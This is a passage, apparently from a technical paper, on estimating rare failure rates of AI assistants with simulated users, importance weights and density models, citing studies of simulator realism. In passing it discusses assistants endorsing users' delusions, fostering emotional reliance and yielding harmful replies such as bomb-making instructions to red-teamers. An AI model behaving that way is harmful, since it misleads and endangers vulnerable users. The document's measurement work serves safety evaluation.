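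The 4% depends on the earlier conversation, so the evaluator has to estimate it each time by generating extra messages. A rough estimate is enough if it is unbiased and independent of the test, because the weight is proportional to the estimate and so chance errors average out over many tests. Kim and colleagues benefit from the same kind of cancellation in their math problems, where the proposal changes only the values in a template.

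Cancellation makes the weights manageable, but the simulator can still be inaccurate. Its accuracy can't be judged from perplexity either, because an unknown part of perplexity comes from the real unpredictability of users. The KL bound gives a sense of the accuracy required. For an estimated rate of one in a million, its threshold is 13.8 nats, which allows only 0.069 nats per token over 200 tokens. UserLM-8b has a perplexity of 4.33 on WildChat, so it would stay below this threshold only if a perfect model's perplexity were at least 4.04.

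### Probabilities that depend on an intent

UserLM-8b's figure of 4.33 is for messages given an intent I. The score is therefore a conditional probability, Û(h | I), and the probability of the user's side of the history is

Û(h) = Σ P(I) × Û(h | I), summed over all intents.

If one conversation in 100,000 has the intent "get confirmation that a neighbor is spying on me", and no other intent makes a particular history at all likely, the history's probability is its score divided by 100,000. An evaluator who leaves out P(I), the probability of the intent, would estimate the failure rate among people with this intent instead of among all users.

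The intent also has to stay fixed throughout the conversation. Suppose half of users have an intent that makes them ask for reassurance again with probability 0.9 at each turn, and the other half do so with probability 0.1. Ten repeated requests then have a probability of about 17%, nearly all of it from the first group. Averaging over intents separately at each turn would give 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

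Computing the sum directly is infeasible because intents are free text. The perplexities give a rough idea of how specific they are. Supplying the intent raises UserLM-8b's log-probability by 0.26 nats per token on WildChat, or 51 nats over 200 tokens. Since P(I) × Û(h | I) is only one term in the sum, an intent can raise the probability of a history by at most a factor of 1/P(I). A typical intent would therefore have a probability of 1 in 10²² or less. This calculation probably exaggerates how rare intents are, because UserLM-8b always had an intent in training and does worse without one partly for that reason, but counting how often each intent occurs is still clearly infeasible.

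An evaluator can avoid the sum by treating the intent as part of the sample. If the proposal first draws an intent from Q and then writes a history with a simulator V, each test gets the weight

[P(I)/Q(I)] × [Û(h | I)/V(h | I)],

apart from the terms that don't involve the user. Averaging over tests then does the summing. If the same simulator writes the text in both cases, the second ratio is 1. The intents can come from N logged conversations, chosen with known probabilities πᵢ, so that the first ratio is 1/(Nπᵢ), as it was for logged histories. An evaluator can thus test worrying intents more often than they occur without knowing the probability of any text. This doesn't work for a history that someone wrote by hand or found by red-teaming, because it has no sampled intent.

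Another option is a user model that is not given an intent, whose score is already the probability of the text. Leaving out the intent seems to worsen the fit mainly on the opening message. In tests by Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, which start at the second user turn, adding the intent changed the perplexity only from 3.21 to 3.13 for one model and from 3.06 to 3.11 for another. An evaluator could therefore take the opening message from a log and score only the follow-ups.

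Before each message, these user simulators write a short evaluation of the assistant's last reply, including a thought and a rating. The perplexities depend on one sampled evaluation, but the probability of the message is an average over all the evaluations the model might have written. Sampling several evaluations and averaging the message's probability under each gives an unbiased estimate of that probability to use in the weight. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would make the estimate too low.

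More detailed descriptions of users make the sum harder. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* that an intent leaves out how a particular person behaves. They add a description of how the person phrases requests and responds to the assistant, and refine it by comparing simulated conversations with the original. This should help a simulator imitate one person, but a description that fits one conversation more closely will usually fit fewer others.

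### Intents written after the conversation

Summing over intents can give the wrong answer even if the evaluator knows every P(I). GPT-4o wrote UserLM's intents after reading the whole conversation, so an intent may contain information about how the assistant replied. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controllable User Simulation* that labels that depend on the assistant's actions generally distort the simulated distribution, a problem they call look-ahead bias.

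In their example, an assistant recommends one of two items. Users buy the better item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the worse one 20% of the time. The assistant in the logs recommended each equally often, so half of the conversations have the label "ends in a purchase". A simulator trained with these labels draws that label half of the time, and when it does, it buys whatever the assistant recommends. If a new assistant always recommends the better item, real users would buy 80% of the time, but simulated users would still buy 50% of the time. The simulation is also wrong for the old assistant, because conversations in which users buy the better item make up 40% of the log but only 25% of simulated conversations.

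Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that when the new assistant differs from the old one, the variance of the ratio of true to simulated user probabilities grows at least geometrically with the number of turns, provided that each turn adds some minimum amount. As a stand-in, they measured the variance in the total number of words users wrote. With a standard simulator, this variance was 1.8 times the real variance after two turns and 7.2 times after six or more.

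UserLM's intents describe broad goals, so they probably reveal less about the assistant than a label such as "ends in a purchase". They can still reveal something, for example when a user takes up a topic the assistant suggested. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend either conditioning only on facts fixed before the conversation or having the simulator generate the user's state at each turn from the text so far. The second approach had a variance ratio of 1.4 after six or more turns, without using any information about the new assistant.

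### Sampling settings and filters

Perplexity describes a model's raw distribution, but evaluators often sample from a modified one. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 0.96 and 0.04. A message that takes the less likely option at five such points becomes about 80 times less likely. Truncated sampling removes the least likely tokens, so some unusual messages can never appear. The evaluator can use either method in a proposal if the weight is computed from the modified probabilities, but truncation may violate coverage.

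When Naous and colleagues used UserLM-8b to simulate coding and math conversations, they added four filters that they hadn't used when measuring perplexity. They prevented messages from starting with "I", "You" or "Here", so a simulated user couldn't write "I think my neighbor is spying on me". They also set the probability of ending the conversation to zero, and generated a new message whenever one had fewer than three or more than 25 words, or repeated the intent or an earlier message word for word. These filters suited their experiment, but the resulting distribution is very different from the one that gave a perplexity of 4.33.

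Rejecting and regenerating messages also changes the probability of those that remain. If a filter accepts a share A of the simulator's messages, each accepted message becomes 1/A times as probable. If A = 0.5 and an evaluator uses the unfiltered probabilities for the proposal, the weight of a five-turn history will be 32 times too large. Self-normalization would remove this error if A were constant, but A depends on the conversation. For example, far more than half of the messages may exceed 25 words after a request for a detailed description.

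Kang and colleagues' *tandem* method is a more elaborate filter. A base model writes several candidate messages, and an instruction-tuned model chooses one without changing it. A message's chance of being chosen therefore depends on the other candidates. With eight candidates, a message can be at most eight times as probable as under the base model, but it can also be arbitrarily rare. The evaluator can easily sample from this distribution but can't obtain its probabilities directly.

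Some commercial interfaces have a similar limitation. They may return no token probabilities, or only those for text the model generated, so they can't be used to score a real user's message. The comparisons above used GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro as prompted simulators but give no perplexity for either. A model behind such an interface can still generate test histories when its probabilities cancel out of the importance weight.

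### Training data and rewards that change the density

Researchers also filter the conversations that a simulator learns from. For example, Naous and colleagues removed a prompt template that occurred in 81,196 WildChat conversations, about 17% of those in English, because it didn't represent natural interaction. That makes sense for a simulator of ordinary users, but people did use the template on the service, so the deployment density includes it. By the bias identity, failures on such prompts contribute almost nothing to R̂, while the remaining conversations count for about 25% too much.

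Naous, Boutilier and colleagues used only conversations that a moderation filter had classified as non-toxic, which probably excluded many of the histories where an assistant is most likely to fail. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, also dropped conversations with a single user turn. This and their other filters reduced 3.2 million conversations to about 199,000.

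The period the data covers also matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains one simulator on the original WildChat data and a second on later conversations with different assistants, to check whether results carry over.

Fine-tuning on real messages pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the data, because the loss is lowest when the two match. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to maximize a reward. Gul and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on user messages, then rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for fooling a classifier trained to recognize simulated users. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, met their standards for both task and naturalness in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8b.

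Their results also suggest that the reward moved the density away from real users. They trained a separate classifier to recognize each simulator's messages. On average, this classifier gave the fine-tuned model's conversations a 25% probability of being real, compared with 9% for those of UserLM-2.0. Kang and colleagues cite a similar earlier result, in which training on a judge's rewards lowered the probability of real human replies. The fine-tuned model that UserLM-2.0 started from is probably the better choice for p-hat, although UserLM-2.0 may well be better for generating test conversations.

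## How simulated users differ from real users

Perplexity is measured on real conversations, but in an evaluation the simulator continues from its own earlier messages and the assistant's replies, so small errors can lead it into conversations that real users rarely have. Several recent studies therefore let simulators carry on whole conversations, then count how often different kinds of behavior occur. These counts measure part of the error in p̂. If a behavior is half as common among simulated users as among real ones, the ratio p̂/p averages one half over the real histories that contain it.

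### Twenty-four simulators compared with real users

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave 24 simulators a summary of what each user had wanted. Each simulator then talked to the same assistant. For every real and simulated conversation, a language model described how the user made requests, responded to answers and supplied background. The researchers turned these descriptions into vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behavior to compare how real and simulated conversations were spread over the clusters.

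Three measures were used to compare the behavior of simulated and real users. Forward KL divergence is high when the simulator rarely shows behaviors common among real users. Backward KL divergence is high when the simulator often shows behaviors rare among real users. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from an even mixture of both. It responds to both kinds of error and can't exceed about 0.69.

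| Compared with real users | Coding: forward KL | Coding: backward KL | Coding: JS | Writing: forward KL | Writing: backward KL | Writing: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.248 | 0.482 | 0.489 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.471 | 0.466 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.411 |
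| Qwen3.5-2B (highest JS) | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.660 |

For the first row, the researchers paired each conversation with one from a different WildChat user with a similar goal. Chance could explain most of the small divergence in that row, since two samples of 5,000 from the same distribution over 500 equally common clusters would have a JS divergence of about 0.025. The divergences for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about 9 times the real-user baseline on coding and more than 20 times on writing. If the divergences were computed with natural logarithms, at least 36% of GPT-5.4's coding conversations and 69% of its writing conversations would have to move to a different cluster to match real users.

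The KL figures shouldn't be used directly in the bounds on the failure rate. Mehri and colleagues smoothed the distributions before computing KL, which lowers the result. Without smoothing, the forward and backward KL divergences must average at least twice the JS divergence, which means at least 0.50 nats for GPT-5.4 on coding. The divergence between whole histories is larger still, because clustering discards any differences within a cluster.

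UserLM-8b comes closest to real users on writing, but its training data overlaps with the test conversations, so Mehri and colleagues warn against taking its results at face value.

Many of the simulators resemble one another. About 30% of simulator pairs had a JS divergence below 0.10, far less than the divergence between any of the simulators and real users. Several simulators may therefore give similar failure rates only because they share the same errors.

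The clusters also show which user behaviors the simulator gets wrong. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom reproduced terse, businesslike messages and blunt instructions, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks. A simulator like this makes the estimated failure rate too low if the assistant fails mostly when users give it too little information, but the estimate may be too high if the failure is encouraging emotional reliance and warm messages provoke it.

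### Mixing simulators

Combining simulators can help because they make different errors. Mehri and colleagues chose at random between two simulators for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 gave a JS divergence of 0.226 on coding and 0.459 on writing, lower than either simulator alone. Mixing Gemini with UserLM-8b gave 0.401 on writing, also lower than either alone, but was slightly worse than Gemini alone on coding. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, gave a worse match than Gemma alone.

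A closer match in behavior doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the failure rate. An even mixture of two simulators gives each history the average of its probabilities under the two, so the estimated failure rate is also the average of their two estimates. If the true rate is 13.8 failures per million and the simulators give 4 and 8, the mixture gives 6, which is less accurate than the second simulator's estimate. A mixture can be more accurate than both simulators only if one estimate is too high and the other is too low.

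Mixtures are more clearly useful as proposals, because an even mixture gives every history at least half the probability that either simulator gives it.

### Users who are too easy to talk to

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, another public dataset. The conversations cover 16 subjects, including cybersecurity, nutrition and job applications. The paper's framework, RealSim, looks at eight aspects of the user's side of a conversation, such as intent, feedback, emotion, personal disclosures and errors in writing.

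Simulated users caused less friction than real users. The prompted simulators wrote an average of between 309 and 2,102 words per conversation, while real users wrote 150. The simulators also tended to make fewer errors, reveal more about themselves and give much more positive feedback. The mix of feedback from one GPT-4o-mini simulator differed from that of real users by a total variation distance of 45%. The distance was only 7% for UserLM, although its training data overlaps with the test data here too.

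Even UserLM missed some differences between topics. For example, it didn't reproduce real users' tendency to express sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names. Its good average is therefore not a reliable guide for studying how an assistant responds to distress.

More elaborate prompts have had mixed results. In RealSim, giving GPT-4o-mini a persona suited to the task increased its distance from real users in personal disclosures from 50% to 78%. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) applies Mehri and colleagues' measures to coding. It reports that simulators varied little when given personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented characters, but came closer to real users when given attributes derived from real conversations. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the prompt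 altered such statistics, but a classifier could still separate real from simulated sessions almost as well as before.

Replacing real users with simulated ones can change how often an assistant fails. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The same agent also handled these tasks with 31 simulators as the customer. The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behavior, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate matched the results with people. The best simulator scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

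About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and to change course quietly when people would have complained.

According to τ-bench's automatic check, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people and 22.2% with the simulator where it succeeded most often. By the bias identity, that simulator gave failing histories on average 61% (22.2/36.4) of their true probability.

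The error was in the opposite direction for four models trained specifically to simulate users or imitate people, including UserLM-8b. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism. For example, UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Failures in such conversations raise the estimated failure rate.

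People in this study were also playing a role with an assigned goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out this limitation in earlier work and instead compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes. A simulator told to buy something can't decide against buying it, so it may stay in conversations that a real customer would leave.

### How users react to a bad reply

Failures in long conversations often follow earlier bad replies, so it matters how simulated users react to bad replies. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About a fifth of the tasks used an assistant designed to be unhelpful and confusing. After each task, participants rated how they had felt at each turn. The average frustration score was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the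 good one.

The researchers then tested whether simulators would react as people had. One simulator had only a prompt telling it to quit if it became too annoyed. Another retrieved similar human conversations as examples, and a third was a model fine-tuned on human conversations. For this test, the two simulators that used human data had data only from the good assistant. With the bad one, they still became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The prompted simulator adapted much less. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary for Google also titled *ConvApparel*, describe the prompted simulator as unnaturally polite and patient.

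This result is encouraging for predicting how users will respond to a new assistant. But the study tested only one kind of bad assistant, and it measured the simulated users' frustration with a language model that tends to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants. All three simulators were also still easy to distinguish from real users. A trained classifier separated human from simulated conversations with 99% accuracy, and counts of words and word pairs alone were enough for 92%. The total variation distance between human and simulated conversations must therefore be close to 1, which makes the corresponding bound on the failure rate useless, although differences in wording alone may cause little bias.

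Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied pushback, a reaction more closely related to failures such as endorsing a delusion. Pushback includes doubting or disputing the reply and insisting on one's own position. In 1,777 WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, Huang compared the real user's next message with messages from GPT-6 Luna. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

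Luna's reaction depended mainly on whether the assistant was right:

| Assistant's previous reply | Pushback from real users | Pushback from Luna | Luna relative to real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% | 1.1 times |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% | 2.1 times |
| Endorsed the user's view, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% | 2.3 times |
| Endorsed the user's view, incorrectly | 12.2% | 58.1% | 4.8 times |

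The difference in the last row could cause a large downward bias. Suppose a harmful conversation develops only if the assistant endorses a false belief five times and the user never objects. If the rates in the table applied independently at each turn, real users would get through all five endorsements without objecting 52% of the time, but Luna would do so only 1.3% of the time because it often corrects the delusion it is supposed to hold. The simulation would make such conversations about 40 times too rare.

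For other failures, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, the bias is small or upward. The first row suggests that Luna applies about the right amount of pressure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50% of challenges in a smaller sample, compared with 21% for real users, so it could make this failure look more common than it is.

Showing Luna examples of real users' reactions didn't make it more sensitive to whether the assistant agreed with it. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown reduced the share of incorrect endorsements it pushed back on from 57% to 41%, still far above the human rate. These figures are less certain than the overall comparison because Huang hadn't planned the breakdown by correctness in advance, and language models judged both correctness and pushback.

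### Training assistants with simulated users

Another way to judge a simulator is to train an assistant with it and see whether people like the result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compares an assistant trained with a language model role-playing a user to one trained with a model fine-tuned on WildChat users. In a study of 283 people, participants preferred the first assistant to the original, untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the second assistant to the original 58% of the time and to the first 57% of the time.

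This difference barely showed when the role-playing simulator acted as the user. Language-model judges gave the two trained assistants scores of 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, compared with 72.9 and 82.5 when the fine-tuned simulator was the user. An evaluator who took role-played users as the target would have concluded that the assistants were equally good.

Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, but larger role-playing models gave no significant improvement. These results favor learning from real users, but they don't show that the fine-tuned simulator reproduces the real frequencies of different kinds of users. Practice with difficult users can improve an assistant even if they are twice as common in simulation as in reality.

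### A simulator that tracked real failure rates

The best evidence in favor of simulators comes from *DIAL*, in which Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) simulate users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. They first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 sessions with real users. They then trained a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones, sampled alternative messages at the points that most affected its classification, and trained the simulator to prefer the alternatives that the classifier scored as most human. They repeated this procedure three times, with a new classifier each time.

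To test the simulators, the researchers ran them with 14 versions of the chatbot and used GPT-5 to look for more than 35 kinds of problems in the chatbot's messages, such as dismissive replies and invented memories. They compared the share of messages with a problem in simulated and real sessions. Across the 14 versions, the correlation between the two shares was 0.53 for the simulator before adversarial training, 0.82 after the second round and 0.78 after the third. It was 0.48 for GPT-4o with only a prompt.

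A correlation of 0.82 means that versions with more problems in simulation also tended to have more in real use. With only 14 versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. The correlation doesn't show whether the simulated rates match the real ones, because it measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. If every simulated rate were a tenth of the real one, the correlation would still be 1.

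Zhu and colleagues found that 3.02% of the chatbot's messages in real sessions had a problem. The rate was between 3.07% and 3.31% with the fine-tuned simulators, and between 0.98% and 2.54% with the prompted models. A fine-tuned simulator can therefore estimate an overall rate to within about 10%, at least for a common kind of failure in the product it learned from.

The simulator was this accurate partly because it received a real user's profile, earlier history and a summary of the session it was supposed to recreate. The mix of users and topics was therefore right from the start. Like the intents that GPT-4o wrote for UserLM, the summary may also have contained information about the old chatbot's replies.

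The total also hides errors in how often particular kinds of failure occur. Simulated sessions contained too many cases of the chatbot contradicting itself or forgetting something, probably because simulated users engaged with a problem for longer. They contained too few cases of the chatbot inventing memories or ending a session too soon. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) similarly scores the overall success rate separately from whether the same episodes fail and whether they fail for the same reasons.

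A simulator can also get the direction of a small change wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested a modification meant to reduce problems in three chatbot models. For one model, the problem rate rose from 2.65% to 3.25% in simulation and from 2.71% to 3.56% in real use. For another, it rose from 1.78% to 2.13% in simulation, a statistically significant increase, but fell from 1.54% to 1.42% in real use, a decrease that could be chance. The simulation results still correctly indicated that the modification didn't work.

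### Rare users in a comparison of averages

A problem rate of 3% is about 2,000 times the rate of 13.8 per million in the worked example with isolated and confirmation-seeking users. All these studies compare at most a few thousand conversations per setting, so they mostly measure common behavior.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such comparisons can miss many of a simulator's faults. The researchers deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as pursuing the wrong goal, ignoring requirements or approving broken work. Each of three existing sets of measures detected only five or six of them. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but their comparison of overall behavior detected the approval of broken work only when every simulated conversation had this fault. When half the conversations had it, the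 comparison did no better than chance.

The original simulator sent more messages than real users did, so a fault that cut its conversations short brought their average length closer to the real one. But the shortened conversations left less opportunity to notice mistakes and ask for corrections, and any failure that appears only late in a conversation would have been left out of the estimate.

In the worked example, users with both traits account for 0.1% of conversations, which makes them much rarer than any of these faults. If a simulator never produced one but got everyone else right, the estimated failure rate would fall from 13.8 to 3.8 per million. Even if these users had their own cluster, their absence would add only about 0.00035 to the JS divergence, 1/80 of the divergence that Mehri and colleagues measured between two groups of real users on coding tasks.

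## Density models fitted to conversation logs

An evaluator who already has test conversations needs only their probabilities. A density model can estimate these even if it cannot write believable messages, as a user simulator must. The model can represent a history by its exact tokens, by a few measured features, or only by the broad group it belongs to. Coarser representations are easier to fit to a log, but they leave out more of what makes an assistant fail. At every level of detail, the model reflects the log's period, users and exclusions.

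### Token-level models and rare text

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check whether a language model estimates it correctly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using artificial languages. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output as the language, so they could compute the true probability of any sentence. They then trained other networks on a million sentences from this language and had them estimate the probabilities of 500,000 new ones.

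The networks gave most of the new sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences or starting from a pretrained model reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. The network gave too much probability to garbled sentences rather than to common ones. LeBrun and colleagues made the garbled sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens at random, up to 30 times per sentence.

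Part of this result is mathematically unavoidable. The average of log(p̂/p) over sentences from the true distribution equals minus the KL divergence, so it is negative for any imperfect model, and every such model underestimates on this measure. But the estimated failure rate depends on the average of p̂/p itself, by the bias identity. If a model assigns half of the failing histories 1.9 times their true probability and the other half 0.1 times, the average log-ratio is −0.83, but the estimated failure rate is correct.

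The garbled sentences are better evidence of bias, because probability given to text that nobody writes has to come from text that people do write. Suppose this halves the probability of failing histories on average. An evaluator who tests only fluent conversations would then estimate 6.9 failures per million in the worked example instead of 13.8. Suppose also that garbled text makes up 0.1% of what the density model generates and the assistant fails on 2% of it. An evaluator who draws the tests from the density model would count an extra 20 failures per million, for a total of 26.9. The same density can therefore give half the true rate or nearly twice it, depending on whether the proposal covers the garbled text.

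The networks also memorized their training data. After about five passes, one network's estimates for its training sentences were almost exactly right, but its estimates for new sentences were still too low. A density model trained on a log may therefore assign higher density to logged histories than to equally likely histories outside the log. If an evaluator tests both logged and newly written histories, the new ones would get weights that are too small. Errors on long sentences were also larger than the average error per token would predict, so an evaluator can't safely extrapolate from short conversations to long ones.

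These experiments used single sentences and networks tiny by current standards, and no direct replication with recent models seems to have been published. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies a related fault, in which rare tokens make generated text less predictable the longer it runs, and gives a reason to expect slow improvement as training sets grow. If the frequencies of words or ideas follow a power law, a larger training set always brings in new items that occur only once. For example, if the item ranked i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, the share of the data made up of these items falls as the inverse cube root of the amount of data, so halving that share takes eight times as much data.

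### Scores from general-purpose models

An evaluator can also score conversations with a language model that was not trained on the log. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to compute the log-probability of the user's side of about 40,000 conversations in which people hired to red-team Anthropic's models tried to get harmful replies. The most harmful fifth of the conversations tended to be less probable than the least harmful fifth, largely because they were longer (the correlation between length and negative log-probability was 0.95). If failures in real use are similar, they happen mostly on improbable text, where LeBrun and colleagues found the largest errors.

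The scores depend heavily on the model. Burden and colleagues give three short conversations that lead to bomb-making instructions, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 rank them in the same order of probability. But GPT-3 gives the most probable one a score of 100 bits and LLaMA-2 gives it 115. Each bit halves the probability, so the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of about 33,000. A ranking is often enough for the paper's purpose, which is to compare how much effort it takes to get harmful output from different models, but an importance weight needs the probability itself.

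Burden and colleagues also write the overall risk as a sum over types of user, conversations and replies, much like the failure rate R. They consider this sum infeasible to compute in practice and propose their measure of effort instead.

### Densities over measured features

One way to avoid token probabilities is to turn each history into a short list of numbers, such as its number of turns, the share of messages that ask for reassurance and a score for how distressed the user sounds. The numbers can also come from an *embedding*, a vector that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A *kernel density estimate* then places a small bump at each of the N logged points and averages them:

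p̂(z) = (1/N) Σ K(z − zᵢ),

where z is the list of numbers for the history being scored and K is the shape of the bump, usually a normal distribution. The width of the bump, called the bandwidth, determines how far each logged history spreads its probability.

This method tends to give rare regions too much probability because the bumps extend into them from crowded regions. Suppose distress scores follow a standard normal distribution and the assistant fails only above 4.75, which one real history in a million exceeds. With a bandwidth of 0.3, the estimated density puts about 2.6 histories per million above that level on average. A bandwidth of 0.1 lowers this to about 1.1. But a log of a million histories has a 37% chance of containing none above 4.75, and the estimate then depends on a handful of histories just below it.

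More features make the data much sparser. If three independent features each range evenly from 0 to 1, a neighborhood spanning a tenth of each range contains about 1,000 of a million logged histories. With ten such features, the chance that it contains any is about 1 in 10,000. Embeddings usually have at least hundreds of dimensions, so an evaluator would have to compress them drastically before fitting a kernel density.

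Computing the weight also requires the density of the same features under the proposal q. The evaluator has to estimate this from samples too, because the probability of a single text under q doesn't show how often q produces texts with a given distress score. This is easier than estimating p because the evaluator can draw as many samples from q as needed. The remaining problem is that histories with identical features may have very different failure probabilities. Sorting histories into groups is the simplest way to see the effect of this.

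### When group frequencies give valid weights

Suppose the evaluator sorts histories into groups, such as topics or the behavioral clusters that Mehri and colleagues used, and counts how many logged histories fall in each. Let P(g) be the share of real use in group g, and let r(g) be the failure rate among real histories in that group. Then

R = Σ P(g) r(g).

Let Q(g) be the share of tests in the group and r_q(g) the failure rate among those tests. Giving each failure the weight P(g)/Q(g) makes the estimate converge to

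Σ Q(g) × [P(g)/Q(g)] × r_q(g) = Σ P(g) r_q(g).

The error is therefore

Σ P(g) × [r_q(g) − r(g)].

The weights are valid if the assistant fails as often on the test histories in each group as on the real histories in that group. (Errors in different groups could also cancel, but an evaluator can't count on that.) The condition holds if the evaluator draws the histories within each group as they occur in real use, as in the original worked example, or if the assistant is equally likely to fail on every history in a group.

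Red-teaming breaks the condition because its purpose is to find the worst conversations. Suppose that in each of the four groups in the worked example, the riskiest 5% of conversations fail 10 times as often as the group's average. The rest then fail about 0.526 times as often as the average. A red-teaming proposal draws 80% of each group's tests from the riskiest 5%, so the tests fail 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.526 = 8.1 times as often as real conversations in the same group. The evaluator knows the four group shares exactly and uses them as weights.

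| Group | Share of real use | Real failures per million histories in the group | Failures per million tests in the group | Contribution to the estimate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 0.1% | 10,000 | 81,100 | 81.1 |
| Isolated only | 1.9% | 100 | 811 | 15.4 |
| Confirmation-seeking only | 0.9% | 100 | 811 | 7.3 |
| Neither | 97.1% | 1 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

The estimate converges to about 112 failures per million, although the true rate is 13.8. The estimate can also be too low. If the tests come from a simulator whose users are more polite and patient than real ones, the assistant may fail less often in each group than it does in deployment.

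To correct the estimate, the evaluator would have to multiply each weight by the ratio of real to test frequency within the group. The ratio is 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 for the riskiest twentieth and 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 for the rest. This effectively splits each group in two, so the evaluator would need the shares of eight groups instead of four.

### Fine and coarse groups

Splitting groups makes the histories within each one more alike but leaves fewer logged histories to count. In a log of a million, about 1,000 histories come from users with both traits, and about 50 of those belong to the riskiest twentieth. The evaluator can estimate that subgroup's share with a relative standard error of about 14%. If the evaluator split the subgroup again, its riskiest twentieth would contain 2.5 logged histories on average and none in about 8% of logs.

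The frequencies of tiny groups are still correct on average over many logs, but the evaluator has only one log. A group that makes up one in 2 million real histories is missing from 61% of million-history logs, and an evaluator using one of those logs would give the group's failures a weight of zero. The other logs overstate the group's share by a factor of at least two. The estimated failure rate is therefore usually too low and occasionally much too high.

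How finely to divide the log therefore depends partly on which error is worse. Parulekar and Liu point out that an underestimate can hide a real failure mode, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or lead auditors to look in the wrong place. They propose a score for rare-event estimates that can penalize one of these errors more than the other and stays finite when the estimate is zero. An evaluator could choose among groupings by using such a score to test them on failures common enough to measure directly.

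### What zero occurrences in a log show

Suppose none of N independent logged histories belongs to a group that the evaluator defined in advance. With 95% confidence, the group's share of real use was below about 3/N, or 3 per million for a log of a million. The group can add at most this limit times its failure rate to R. If the assistant fails on 1% of the group's histories, the group adds at most 0.03 failures per million, which is negligible if the total is around 13.8. If the assistant always fails on them, the group could add up to 3 per million.

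A zero count sets no lower limit on a group's share. Similarly, Wu and Hilton observe that a sample with no failures provides no way to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The 3/N upper limit also requires independent observations. If a log contains a million prompts from 1,000 people and none of those people has a certain trait, 0.3% of the population could still have it, because N is the number of people.

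The evaluator must define the group before looking at the log, because the set of all histories missing from the log also has zero occurrences, yet nearly every future conversation belongs to it. For groups that turn out to be empty, the Good–Turing estimate is a better tool. It estimates the combined probability of everything unseen as the number of items seen exactly once, divided by N. LeBrun and colleagues applied it to web text and found that sequences of three or more words still had a substantial chance of being new after more than 10 million observations.

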